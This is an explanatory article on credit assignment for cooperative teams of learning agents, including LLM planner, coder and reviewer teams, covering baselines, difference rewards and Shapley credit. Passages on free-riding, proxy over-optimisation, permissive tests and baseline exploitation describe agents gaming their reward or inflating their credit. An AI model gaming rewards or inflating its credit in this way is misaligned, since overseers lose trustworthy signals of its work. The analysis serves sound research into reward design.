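# Counterfactual credit assignment and baseline exploitation among agents that share one objective

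## Many learners trained on one shared reward

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that earned high rewards become more likely. Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning applies this to several learners, or agents, that work on one task. The simplest way to train them is to score the team's joint result and give every agent that same number, a shared reward. All the agents then have the same goal, but the reward doesn't show which of them earned it. Working that out is the credit assignment problem.

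Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, asked which private rewards for individual learners will produce a high score for the whole system when each learner pursues its own reward. They had satellites, planetary rovers and network routing in mind. The same question now arises for teams of large language models (LLMs). *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a formulation in which an agent's prompt is its observation, its complete response is its action, and all the agents share one reward. One training method of this kind, MAGRPO (Multi-Agent Group Relative Policy Optimization), gives every agent in a run the same learning signal, as *MAS-OPD* (2026) explains. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, sorted 84 works and tagged ten as using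 a shared reward and fifteen as using a hybrid. Only one explicitly estimates the value of a single message by comparing it with an alternative. Zhang picked the works by hand and warns against reading the counts as shares of the field.

Replacing the shared reward with a separate number for each agent raises three questions. The first is how to compute that number. The second is whether it reduces free-riding and the gaming of a flawed score. The third is whether an agent can raise its number by worsening the baseline it is compared against, without helping the team.

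### A planner, a coder and a reviewer

The running example is a small team of three language models, each with its own parameters, the adjustable numbers that training changes. A planner reads a customer's request and writes a plan. A coder reads the request and the plan and writes a program. A reviewer reads the request, the plan and the program, and either approves the program or returns a corrected version. A set of tests then runs on the final program, and the team's score is the percentage of tests that the program passes. Under a shared reward, if the program passes 80 per cent of the tests, each model receives a reward of 80.

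The case is invented but close to real systems. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes teams where one agent drafts, another executes and a third checks, and it frames credit assignment as the question of what each message was worth. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) trains a coder and a tester on a team reward plus a local reward for each role. The coder's local reward puts a weight of 0.8 on the share of reference tests that its code passes and splits the rest between building and running without error. Such local rewards are one solution, but somebody has to write a new one for every role, and raising a local reward is not guaranteed to raise the team's score. This motivates deriving a number for each agent, called its credit, from the team's score itself.

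### How a learner uses its reward

Most of the methods that matter here are policy-gradient methods. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a policy-gradient learner changes its parameters a little after each batch of runs. In the form that Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives for the basic algorithm, REINFORCE, the change after one action is proportional to

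(R − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here s is the situation, a is the action the agent took, π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave that action, and R is the reward that followed. The baseline b is a number subtracted from the reward before the update. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action more likely. The difference R − b sets how far to move them, and a negative value moves them the other way.

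Subtracting a baseline b from the reward does not change the agent's average update, provided that b does not depend on the action the agent took. This is because action probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of one action must lower the others. If every action earned the same reward, the resulting updates, weighted by how often each action occurs, would cancel. Subtracting b changes the reward for every action by the same amount, so its effects cancel in the same way.

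Suppose the coder uses a library function in 80 per cent of runs and writes its own routine in the other 20, and that the first choice scores 70 and the second 60. Its policy has one parameter, the log-odds of choosing the library. A run with the library gives a push of 0.2 times the reward towards the library, and a run with its own routine gives a push of 0.8 times the reward away from it. With no baseline, those pushes are +14 and −48, and their weighted average is +1.6. With the coder's average score of 68 subtracted from each reward, the pushes become +0.4 and +6.4, and the weighted average is still +1.6. Single runs no longer push in opposite directions, and the gap between them has shrunk from 62 to 6, so the coder needs far fewer runs to learn to favour the library.

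The proviso matters just as much. Suppose the subtracted number is 70 after the library and 50 after the home-made routine. The credits are then 0 and 10, the average push is −1.6, and training drives the coder towards the worse program. Designers therefore take care to keep an action out of its own baseline. A common method samples several responses to one prompt and compares each one's reward with the mean reward of the others. Lambert notes that leaving out the response being judged keeps the estimate exactly unbiased.

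*Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) states that, when agents act at the same moment, an agent's baseline can be any function of the situation and the other agents' actions without changing that agent's expected update. When agents act in turn, later actions respond to earlier ones, so *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent's baseline depend only on what came before that agent's action. In the running case, the reviewer's baseline may use the coder's program, but the planner's may not, because the plan helped to shape that program.

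### Why learning from a shared reward is slow

If ten agents each add an independent amount with the same variance to the team's score, the score has ten times the variance of one agent's contribution, because variances of independent amounts add up. An agent's own action therefore accounts for a tenth of the variation in its reward, and its teammates account for the rest.

Suppose each agent in a team of ten chooses with equal chance between a good action, which adds one point to the team score, and a bad one, which subtracts one. When an agent chooses well, the team score is above average in half of its runs, exactly average in about a quarter, and below average in about a quarter. In the below-average runs, the agent's update makes the good action less likely. With a hundred agents, this happens in about 42 per cent of the runs in which an agent chooses well. Averaging over many runs corrects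 the error, but an agent in a team of ten needs four and a half times as many runs as one in a team of three to estimate the effect of its own action with equal precision.

MAGRPO subtracts the team's average score on the same task, which removes the part of the score that comes from the task being easy or hard. It does not remove the variation caused by what the nine teammates did differently from one run to the next.

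In a real team, the planner, coder and reviewer contribute unequally, and their contributions are not independent, since a bad plan makes the program worse. But theory supports the general trend in this sum. Kuba and colleagues proved that the extra variance teammates add to an agent's update is of an order that grows linearly with their number. Deshmukh and colleagues derive linear growth for shared credit in teams that act in turn. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) gives an earlier and more pessimistic result. In its cooperative example with two actions per agent, the probability of a step in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents. The paper describes the example as somewhat artificial. The variance of the update in this example also falls as agents join, so low variance alone does not show that the signal is useful.

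It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Deshmukh and colleagues built artificial tasks in which they could calculate the correct credit exactly. With sixteen agents, the squared error of the shared signal was thirty times that of their agent-specific estimate. The effect on learning was much smaller. In teams of ten, agent-specific credit cut normalised regret, a measure of how far the team fell short of the best available reward, by 18 per cent.

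### The difference reward

The obvious remedy is to subtract the teammates' part. The difference reward is the team's score minus the score the team would have had if one agent had acted differently or been absent:

credit of agent i = R(what the team did) − R(the same, with agent i's action replaced)

The second term is the counterfactual, which serves here as the agent's baseline. Suppose the finished program scores 80, and the coder's version scored 65 before the reviewer changed it. The reviewer's credit is 15. If the team would have scored 70 with the coder working from the request without a plan, the planner's credit is 10. The coder's credit is harder to calculate, because without a coder there is no program to test. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same problem in a pair of models, a Thinker that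 reasons and a Solver that answers. Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so the Solver gets a different signal, based on the team's result and the Solver's result when it works alone.

Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, name two properties that such a reward should have. Credit is aligned, or factored, if it ranks an agent's actions as the team's score does while the other agents' actions stay fixed. The reviewer's credit passes, because the 65 is the same whatever the reviewer writes: a better correction that lifts the program to 85 lifts the credit to 20. The other property is learnability, how far an agent's credit reflects its own action and not its teammates' variation. A shared reward is trivially aligned, and its weakness is learnability, which gets worse as the system grows. (Tumer and Agogino also describe the aristocrat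 utility, which subtracts the expected score over the agent's own possible actions.)

Each of the ten agents can be credited with the shared reward minus the reward the team would get if that agent's action were replaced with a fixed default and the other nine actions stayed the same. The nine teammates' contributions appear in both terms and cancel, so the agent's own action accounts for all of the variance in its credit. If the teammates instead act afresh in the comparison run, as language models that sample their answers may do, their contributions no longer cancel. The variance of the credit is then nineteen times that of one agent's contribution, compared with ten times for the plain shared reward.

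### Free-riding, faulty scores and the baseline

An agent free-rides when it contributes less than the team's interest calls for and relies on others for the result. For example, a reviewer that passes every program unread still receives a reward of 80 whenever the coder does well. Li and colleagues argue that shared rewards can encourage free-riding because a redundant agent gets a positive update it did nothing to earn, whereas the difference reward would give it zero.

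That argument needs some care. If the reviewer's choices don't affect the score, the unearned updates average out to zero by the cancellation above. Li and colleagues establish the same point by proving that, under their independence assumption, subtracting the counterfactual leaves the expected update unchanged. So a shared reward does not, on average, reinforce low effort. It gives the reviewer a weak incentive to review well, but variation from the other agents obscures it. If training also penalizes each agent for the length of its own answers, the reviewer gets a clear signal about the penalty for careful reviewing and a noisy one about the benefit, which seems the more likely route to free-riding.

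So far the score has stood for what the customer wants, but it seldom does so exactly. The true objective is what the designers want, as measured by a check that training does not use, which in the running case is a second set of tests. The percentage on the first set is a proxy reward, an imperfect score that stands in for the true objective. If the first set never tries an empty input, a program that crashes on one can still earn 100. The problem gets worse when an agent writes the tests. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that rewarding a test simply because all correct programs pass it encourages trivial or overly permissive tests. *ExecCritic* (2026), which trains a test-writing agent and a repairing agent separately, notes that one difficulty of training them jointly is that they may adapt to each other rather than to the task.

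Often there are no tests to run, so a learned model, called a reward model, produces the proxy reward instead, for instance by reading the program and predicting how highly a human would rate it. Lambert calls this signal at best a proxy and therefore prone to over-optimisation, which is training past the point where a higher proxy reward still means a better true result. The team in the running example would be over-optimising if its training score kept rising from 80 to 95 while its score on the second set of tests fell from 75 to 70.

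Difference rewards also allow baseline exploitation, in which an agent raises its credit by lowering the counterfactual score instead of improving the team's result. This works because credit is the team's score minus the counterfactual score. Say the reviewer always fills in the error handling, and the coder, trained alongside it, gradually stops writing any. The finished program still scores 80, but without the reviewer it would now score 40 instead of 65. The reviewer's credit has risen from 15 to 40, and the customer has gained nothing. A correction doesn't lower the baseline in the run where the reviewer makes it, because the drop comes through the coder's later training. It is therefore harder to tell whether a learner's own updates would steer it towards such a drop than whether the drop would increase its credit.

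## Choosing what each agent is compared with

The difference reward is the team's score minus the score it would have had if one agent had acted differently, so the agent's credit for the same run depends on which alternative is used. The reviewer, for example, might have approved the program unread, done whatever it usually does, been missing from the team, or made a fresh attempt at the same correction.

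Let aᵢ be the action of agent i, a₋ᵢ the actions of all its teammates, and R(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) the team's score. Suppose first that all the agents act at the same moment, so none can respond to another. The planner, coder and reviewer don't act simultaneously, and we return to them after this simpler case.

### Four comparisons

The simplest option is a default action cᵢ that the designer fixes in advance:

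credit of agent i = R(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − R(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Wolpert and Tumer called this the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film whose hero sees the world as it would be if he had never existed. In 1999 they always set the default to zero, but later they allowed any fixed value and asked which works best.

A designer can instead subtract the score that the agent's current policy would earn on average, with the teammates' actions unchanged:

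credit of agent i = R(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Σₓ πᵢ(x) R(x, a₋ᵢ)

The sum runs over every action x available to the agent, and πᵢ(x) is the probability that its policy assigns to x. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), named this the aristocrat utility because it compares what the agent did with what it does on average. Average-action baselines are still widely used. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives COMA, which estimates the baseline with a learned model, as the canonical example.

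Ablation removes the agent and runs the team without it:

credit of agent i = R(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − R₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ)

In ablation, R₋ᵢ is the score of the team without agent i. If the agent has the option of doing nothing, ablation gives the same credit as using that option as the default. Ablation only works if the team can run without the agent, so it can't be used for the coder.

The last option is to draw a second action aᵢ′ from the agent's own policy and subtract the score that it would have earned:

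credit of agent i = R(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − R(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)

This equals the average-action credit when averaged over many draws. Language models need an approximation like this because the average-action formula sums over every message the model could write.

### Alignment and learnability

All four credits have the form R(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − b(a₋ᵢ), where the baseline b does not depend on the action that agent i took. (The resampled action is random, but the action actually taken has no influence on the draw.) Any credit of this form is aligned: with the teammates' actions fixed, it ranks the agent's actions exactly as R does. To see why, compare two actions x and y:

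[R(x, a₋ᵢ) − b(a₋ᵢ)] − [R(y, a₋ᵢ) − b(a₋ᵢ)] = R(x, a₋ᵢ) − R(y, a₋ᵢ)

The baseline cancels. If x beats y by ten points under the shared reward, it also beats y by ten points under the credit.

Rewarding each agent with its own credit gives the same Nash equilibria as rewarding it with the team's score. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one per agent, from which no agent can raise its own reward by changing its action alone. When only one agent changes its action, its credit and the team's score change by the same amount, so any change that raises one raises the other. Agents that take turns improving their own credit therefore also raise the team's score at every step.

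The team's score can still get stuck below its maximum. Suppose two agents must each pick a file format without consulting each other. The team scores 80 if both pick JSON, 60 if both pick CSV, and 0 if they differ. When both pick CSV, either agent would lower the score from 60 to 0 by switching alone, so both picking CSV is an equilibrium under the shared reward and under every credit of this form. Wolpert and Tumer accordingly guarantee that the equilibria of an aligned system are local maxima of the team's score, which may be well below the best one.

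Wolpert and Tumer compared the learnability of different credits by measuring its inverse, which they called opacity. Opacity is roughly how much the credit changes when the teammates' actions change, divided by how much it changes when the agent's own action changes. Deshmukh and colleagues use a simpler version, the variance of the credit over the teammates' actions with the agent's own action fixed.

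As the cancellation above shows, subtracting a baseline doesn't change how the credit responds to the agent's own action, so any improvement must come from reducing its response to teammates' actions. *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* makes this argument for the wonderful life utility, which responds to the agent's own action exactly as the team's score does but usually responds much less to everyone else's. Wolpert and Tumer found that the average-action baseline gives the lowest expected opacity of any credit of this form, under some approximations that they describe as usually benign.

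An aligned credit generally can't remove the teammates' influence completely. If the better action for an agent depends on what its teammates do, a credit that ranks the agent's actions correctly must depend on that too.

Designers may not want perfect alignment. Wolpert and Lawson (2001), in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, simulated 50 agents whose opening moves started a process that then ran by itself, and the team's score depended on how the process turned out. Some of the credits were slightly misaligned but much less noisy, and these consistently led to better team results than the aligned ones. The processes were simple linear and quadratic ones, so the result shows only that a small bias can be worth accepting for a large cut in noise, not how small the bias must be in a team of language models.

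### A worked example

Suppose agent 1 writes half of a program and either tests its half or skips testing. Its teammate writes the other half, either well or badly. The default action is to skip testing. The average-action credit depends on how often agent 1 currently tests, which is in half of its runs.

| Teammate | Agent 1 | Team score | Default-action credit | Average-action credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
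| does well | tests | 0.9 | 0.3 | +0.15 |
| does well | skips | 0.6 | 0 | −0.15 |
| does badly | tests | 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.15 |
| does badly | skips | 0.1 | 0 | −0.15 |

Testing always adds 0.3 to the team's score. But under the shared reward, agent 1 can receive 0.6 for skipping in one run and 0.4 for testing in another, because the teammate's work affects the score more than its own does. If the teammate does well half the time, agent 1's choice accounts for only about 26 per cent of the variance in the shared reward, compared with all of the variance in either credit.

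Suppose the policy has one parameter, the log-odds of testing. The shared reward pushes that parameter towards testing by 0.45, −0.30, 0.20 and −0.05 in the table's four rows, from top to bottom. The default-action credit pushes it by 0.15 after testing and by 0 after skipping, while the average-action credit pushes it by 0.075 in every run. The average push is 0.075 in all three cases, and only the variation between runs differs.

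In this example, testing is worth 0.3 whatever the teammate does. The choice of default matters more when an action's value depends on the teammates. Wolpert and Tumer tested this choice on such a problem. Each week, their players chose which of seven nights to spend at a bar that is dull when few people come and unpleasant when too many do. The team's score was the total enjoyment over all seven nights. Wolpert and Tumer compared three defaults: staying at home, attending every night, and attending a fraction of every night in proportion to average attendance. No player could choose the fractional default, which was used only to calculate credit.

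When each player attended one night a week, players quickly reached the best possible score with the fractional default, and staying at home gave quite good results. Attending every night was a poor default, but it caught up when players had to attend six nights out of seven and it was almost the same as their usual behaviour. The shared reward worked adequately with few players but fell behind as their number grew. On this problem, then, a default close to normal behaviour worked best. A language model has no equivalent of attending a seventh of each night, because plans cannot be averaged. The nearest substitute is to redraw the message from the model's own policy.

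However, the stay-at-home default had a practical advantage, because a player could calculate it from the attendance on only the nights it went out. The fractional default required the attendance on all seven nights.

### Why average-action credit cannot rank policies

The average-action credit has a mean of zero under any policy, which is harmless in training but misleading elsewhere. The mean is zero because, for fixed teammates' actions, the first term averages to Σₓ πᵢ(x) R(x, a₋ᵢ) over the agent's own choices, and the formula subtracts this same quantity.

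If agent 1 tests in 90 per cent of its runs, for example, it earns 0.03 when it tests and −0.27 when it skips, so its average credit is 0.9 × 0.03 − 0.1 × 0.27 = 0. An agent that always tests also averages zero, as does one that never tests. With a teammate that does well half the time, the team scores 0.65 on average if agent 1 always tests and 0.35 if it never does. Average credit is therefore no help in choosing between two versions of agent 1.

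The proof of the claim about equilibria assumes that the baseline is a fixed function of the teammates' actions, but the average-action baseline also depends on the agent's own policy. If the designer recalculated the baseline for every policy the agent might adopt, every policy would earn the agent zero, and every combination of policies would be an equilibrium. Wolpert and Tumer noticed a version of this problem. Once an agent starts to pursue its average-action credit, its action probabilities change, so the quantity it was pursuing is no longer its average-action credit. They recommended fixed defaults partly for this reason.

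A policy-gradient learner avoids the problem by holding the baseline fixed during each update and recalculating it afterward. Each update then favors the actions that did better than the agent's current average, which moves the policy in the right direction even though the average credit is zero. If the training code also differentiated the baseline, the two parts of the gradient would cancel and the agent would learn nothing.

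An agent's credit can depend heavily on the comparison used. If a planner writes the same excellent plan every time, its average-action credit is zero, because none of its plans is better or worse than its usual one. Its ablation credit may still be large, because the team would do much worse without it. Either can be used for training, but only the ablation credit helps someone decide whether to keep the planner.

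### When agents act in turn

The formulas so far change one agent's action and hold the others fixed. Deleting the planner's plan while keeping the program and the correction unchanged leaves the final program the same, so the tests give the same score. The planner's credit is then zero for every plan, because a plan affects the score only through what the coder does next. This credit is strictly aligned, since R doesn't distinguish between plans either when the later actions are fixed, but it is useless for telling good plans from bad ones.

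The later agents therefore have to be free to respond. Deshmukh and colleagues define a sequential aristocrat utility for this purpose. Let hᵢ be everything that exists when agent i's turn comes, meaning the task and all the earlier agents' outputs:

credit of agent i = R − E[R | hᵢ]

The baseline E[R | hᵢ] is the average score the team would reach from the point where agent i acts, if agent i drew its action from its current policy and every later agent responded to what it received. The baseline depends only on what came before agent i's action.

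Baselines of this kind still cancel when actions are compared, even after averaging over the later agents' responses. Deshmukh and colleagues also prove that when the credit is averaged over those responses and then squared, E[R | hᵢ] gives the smallest expected value of any baseline that depends only on hᵢ. This holds for the same reason that the mean is the number with the smallest average squared distance from a set of values. Subtracting this baseline removes the part of the result that can be predicted from the earlier agents' work.

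The later agents' luck is still present in R. Averaging it out as well gives

credit of agent i = E[R | hᵢ, aᵢ] − E[R | hᵢ]

which is how far the agent's action moved the expected result. Suppose the team expects a score of 60 when the request arrives. The plan raises the expected score to 72, a disappointing program lowers it to 66, and an unusually good correction produces a final score of 80. The planner's credit is 12, the coder's is −6 and the reviewer's is 14. These add up to 20, the amount by which the team beat its expectation. Under a shared reward the coder would have received 80 for a program that made things worse.

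The part of the credit that passes through later agents matters more when those agents react strongly to earlier actions. Deshmukh and colleagues ran artificial tasks with and without this part. Leaving it out did no harm, and sometimes helped slightly, when the later agents had no systematic tendency to follow earlier actions. When the tendency was strong, the full credit did better.

Here too, the designer can use the score from a resampled message in place of the baseline. The designer keeps hᵢ, draws a new message from agent i, and re-runs every later agent. The resulting score has mean E[R | hᵢ], so subtracting it is correct on average but noisy in any single run.

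### Which comparisons preserve the team's gradient

An agent's gradient is the direction in which changing its parameters raises the team's expected score fastest. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) asked which credits keep an agent's average update equal to that gradient. Their framework covers agents that work in turn and agents that work in parallel, such as a pool of models that each answer a question while a router picks one answer to send out.

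Their condition on the baseline b is

E[b | hᵢ, aᵢ] = E[b | hᵢ]

The expected value of an agent's baseline must not depend on the agent's action. As long as that holds, the baseline can be random and badly wrong. Li and colleagues assume a special case of this condition, that the score without the agent is statistically independent of what the agent wrote in the current run, given the task and the teammates' parameters. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) had already proved that subtracting a difference-reward baseline leaves the expected update unchanged, even when a learned model of the reward supplies the baseline.

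Every credit that meets the condition has the same average update as the shared reward, so none of them gives the agents a different goal. Ben-Gal and Tong point out that such credits can help only by reducing noise. The guarantee covers a single update with the teammates' parameters held fixed. It doesn't address how the teammates' later training might change the baseline.

Ben-Gal and Tong distinguish two ways of treating agents left out of a comparison. Retention keeps them in the team but averages over what they might have done under their current policies. Removal deletes them and runs the team without them. With either method, a designer can measure an agent's contribution against all of its teammates' actual outputs or against only some of them.

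Under retention, every such contribution preserves the gradient. Both scores in the comparison are averages for the real team, so an action that raises the agent's contribution also raises the real team's expected score. The same is true of the Shapley value, which averages an agent's contributions over all orders in which the team could be assembled. When one agent acts at each stage, as with the planner, coder and reviewer, the retention baseline is E[R | hᵢ], the baseline of the sequential aristocrat utility.

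When agents are credited by removing team members, only comparing the full team with the team without the agent is guaranteed to preserve the gradient. Any other removal comparison is between two reduced teams, and what helps a reduced team may not help the full one. Suppose two models answer maths questions and a designer credits one with the score it would get alone. That model earns as much credit for learning to answer questions its partner already gets right as for learning to answer those its partner gets wrong.

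A common training rule for such pools, which rewards only the model whose answer the router picks, doesn't preserve the gradient. Suppose two models both give correct answers that would score 1, and the router picks model 1's answer 80 per cent of the time. Removing model 1 wouldn't change the score, so its contribution is zero, yet the rule gives it an average reward of 0.8. The rule therefore trains models to be picked, and Ben-Gal and Tong prove that the error in its update comes entirely from the reward a model takes from its competitors.

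Other credits that preserve the gradient can give less noisy updates than the average-action baseline. Suppose agent 1 now tests in 90 per cent of its runs. The default-action credit gives pushes of 0.03 after testing and 0 after skipping, while the average-action credit gives 0.003 after testing and 0.243 after skipping. Both average 0.027, but the average-action pushes are far more uneven. According to Ben-Gal and Tong, the best baseline weights each score by the square of how strongly that action moves the parameters, and a rare action moves them most. Here, that baseline puts 90 per cent of its weight on the score for skipping and gives a push of 0.027 every time. A designer using policy gradients needs low noise in the updates, which is a different target from low opacity.

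Whether less noise produces better agents seems to depend on team size. Ben-Gal and Tong trained copies of a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on school maths problems, with a router choosing one answer. With three agents, none of the credit signals clearly beat the shared reward. With nine, they trained copies of the same agent side by side on different signals, and the copy trained on an estimated removal credit beat the shared-reward copy in 24 of 30 comparisons. At twice the learning rate that worked best for the shared reward, four of ten shared-reward copies had lost more than five percentage points of accuracy by the end of training, and none of the removal-credit copies had. In the nine-agent test, the router picked at random and the agents never saw one another's work, so the test isolates the effect of noise but is weak evidence about teams in which one agent builds on another's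 output.

### What the training data can reveal

A valid credit may still be impossible to calculate from the available data. Ben-Gal and Tong show that the team's scores alone are not enough to calculate it. Suppose two agents each output 0 or 1 at random. In one system the team's score is agent 1's output, and in the other it is agent 2's. Both systems produce the same pattern of scores, although agent 1 decides everything in the first and nothing in the second. The designer therefore needs records that pair each score with what every agent did.

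Given such records, a designer can learn retention contributions without extra runs by training a model to predict the team's score from the task and a random selection of the agents' outputs, with the rest hidden. The choice of what to hide must be independent of the outputs and the score. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the prediction becomes the average score given the visible outputs, which is what retention requires. They do not show how quickly a real model would approach that average.

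Removal is harder, because ordinary training records contain no runs of the team without its planner, so someone has to make them. Routing is an exception, because every model's answer is on record and removing a model only changes the router's odds of picking each of the others. The scores of the unpicked answers are missing, but the designer can correct for this by giving more weight to the scores of answers that the router seldom picks. This correction works only if the designer knows the probability of picking each answer, none of those probabilities is close to zero, and, given those probabilities, whether an answer is picked is unrelated to how good it is.

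Ben-Gal and Tong's proof that the average training update is correct holds whether the model of the baseline is perfect or untrained. However, any error in the model changes the estimated contribution by the same amount. If the model puts the reviewer's baseline at 50 when the true value is 65, the reviewer's average update is still correct, but its credit overstates its contribution by 15 points in every such run.

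This tolerance for error applies only to the subtracted term. A designer might also replace the team's actual score with a prediction, and credit the agent with the difference between the predictions with and without its output. Ben-Gal and Tong's guarantee does not cover that credit, because the model takes the agent's own output as input and its errors can vary with what the agent writes. A coder could then raise its credit by writing code that the model scores too highly.

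## Dividing credit when contributions overlap

In the example above, testing added 0.3 to the score whatever the teammate did. Agents in a real team often duplicate or depend on each other's work, and their difference rewards can then add up to much less or much more than the team's result.

Suppose a team's program scores 1 if it works and 0 if it fails, and each agent's credit is the team's score minus the score the team would get without that agent. If two reviewers both catch the program's only bug, each earns 1 − 1 = 0 because the other would still have caught it, although the program would have failed if both were absent. If the program instead has two bugs and each reviewer can find only one of them, a different one for each, removing either reviewer makes the program fail. Each reviewer then earns 1 − 0 = 1, and the credits sum to twice the team's score.

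### What a backup learns

A backup can get zero credit in one run and still earn credit over many runs. If each of two reviewers independently catches the single bug 90 per cent of the time, a reviewer that catches it gets a credit of 1 in the tenth of runs where its partner misses it and 0 in the rest. The average is 0.1, which is how much a second catch adds to the team's chance of success. If training subtracts 0.05 for the length of a careful review, both have reason to keep reviewing. If it subtracts 0.3, one of them will tend to stop, and the other's credit for catching the bug then rises towards 1, so the team keeps one reviewer.

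Counterfactual credit can eliminate a useful backup when training doesn't include the failures the backup is there to catch. If the main reviewer never misses a bug in training, the backup gets zero credit in every run, and even a tiny length penalty trains it to stop reading. The team then has no backup when it meets harder programs. A shared reward has the same weakness, because the score in training is 1 whether or not the backup reads the program.

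When agents instead depend on each other, each earns a counterfactual credit of 1 if both succeed, which gives an agent a reason to become hard to do without (discussed in a later section). But if both reviewers start out poor, the first one to find its bug earns no credit, because the other bug still breaks the program. The shared reward is also 0, so neither signal rewards the first step.

### Averaging over orders of arrival

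Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, always add up to the team's result. If agents join the team one at a time, each is credited with the change in the score when it joins, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. The first reviewer to join gets a credit of 1 when either reviewer is enough, and the second gets it when both are needed. Each reviewer therefore averages ½ in both cases.

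A team of three shows the two rules side by side. A coder writes a program with one bug, and either of two reviewers can fix it. The difference rewards are 1 for the coder and 0 for each reviewer. There are six orders in which the three can join:

| Order | Agent whose arrival makes the program work |
|---|---|
| coder, reviewer 1, reviewer 2 | reviewer 1 |
| coder, reviewer 2, reviewer 1 | reviewer 2 |
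| reviewer 1, coder, reviewer 2 | coder |
| reviewer 1, reviewer 2, coder | coder |
| reviewer 2, coder, reviewer 1 | coder |
| reviewer 2, reviewer 1, coder | coder |

The coder completes the team in four of the six orders and each reviewer in one, so the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. For a team of n agents, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

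Here S runs over every group of agent i's teammates, including the empty group, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the score the group would reach alone. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the agents in which exactly the agents in S arrive before agent i.

If an empty team scores zero, Shapley values sum to the full team's score. They give interchangeable agents equal credit and give nothing to an agent that never changes any group's score. If the score is the sum of two parts, each agent's credit is the sum of its credits for the parts. The Shapley value is the only rule with all four properties. Difference rewards need not sum to the full team's score, but they have the other three properties.

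Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014) show in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* that the Shapley value and the difference reward are closely related. One can write any team score as a sum of pieces, each counted only when every member of some group is present. The Shapley value splits each piece equally among the group's members, while the difference reward gives each member the whole piece. If a team scores 1 when at least one of two reviewers is present, the pieces are 1 for the first reviewer, 1 for the second, and −1 for the pair, because the two together still score only 1. When both are present, each reviewer gets 1 − ½ = ½ under the Shapley value and 1 − 1 = 0 under the difference reward.

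In the running example, the full team scores 80, the team without the reviewer scores 65, and the team without the planner scores 70. We assume that the coder alone would score 50 and that any team without a coder would score 0. The difference rewards are 10 for the planner, 80 for the coder and 15 for the reviewer, which sum to 105. The Shapley values are about 5.8, 65.8 and 8.3, which sum to 80.

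Under the even split, a reviewer with a credit of ½ may be redundant or indispensable, so a designer can't tell from its Shapley value whether the team could manage without it. The difference reward shows this directly.

### Stable arrangements that fall short

A team trained on difference rewards can settle on an arrangement that no single agent can improve, as with the two agents that both picked CSV. Suppose two reviewers each choose one part of a program to check, and a second check of the same part adds nothing. The first can check the login code, worth 10 points, or the payment code, worth 9. The second can check the login code or the help pages, worth 1. If the first checks the login code and the second checks the help pages, the team scores 11. Either reviewer would lower the score to 10 by switching alone, but if both switched, the team would score 19.

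Vetta (2002), in *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies*, showed that any equilibrium reaches at least half of the best possible team score when adding an agent never lowers the score and adds less the more agents are already there. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) lists the bound's conditions on rewards: each agent must receive at least its marginal contribution, and the rewards together must not exceed the team's score.

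If every agent's action from the best arrangement were added to the current arrangement, diminishing returns would limit the total gain to the sum of what each action would add by itself. Each of these amounts is at most what the agent would earn by switching to that action, which in an equilibrium is no more than it earns now. The agents' current rewards sum to at most the current score, so the best score is at most twice the current one.

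Difference rewards and Shapley credit meet both conditions on rewards. The shared reward doesn't, because it gives every agent the full score, but the bound still covers it because it has the same equilibria as the difference reward. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) extends the bound to agents that pursue partly the total and partly their own payoff, which resembles training on a mixture of shared reward and individual credit.

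The bound is of little use for a planner and a coder, who depend on each other's work. If a program works only when both are careful, neither gains by being the only careful one. Both being careless is then an equilibrium, with a score of 0 even though the best possible score is 1.

### Whether Shapley credit stays aligned

In the two-reviewer example, Shapley credit gets the team out of the poor arrangement by rewarding a change that at first lowers the team's score. When two reviewers check the same part, they split its value equally. The second reviewer earns 1 on the help pages and would earn 5 by joining the first on the login code, so it switches, and the team's score drops from 11 to 10. The first reviewer now earns 5 and would earn 9 on the payment code, so it switches too, and the team's score rises to 19.

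Shapley credit is therefore not aligned, and this misalignment can lower the team's score. Suppose the first reviewer can check only the login code, and the help pages are worth 4. The best arrangement puts the second reviewer on the help pages, for a team score of 14. Under Shapley credit, the second reviewer gets 4 for checking the help pages but 5 for duplicating the login check, so it duplicates the check and the team scores 10. The difference reward would give it 4 for the help pages and 0 for the duplicate.

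Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, analysed the general form of this problem. Each agent picks one item from its own list, the team scores the total value of the items picked, and the credit for an item depends on its value and on how many agents picked it. They proved formulas for the team's score at the worst and best equilibria a credit rule can produce, as a fraction of the best possible score. The Shapley figures below come from putting equal sharing into those formulas.

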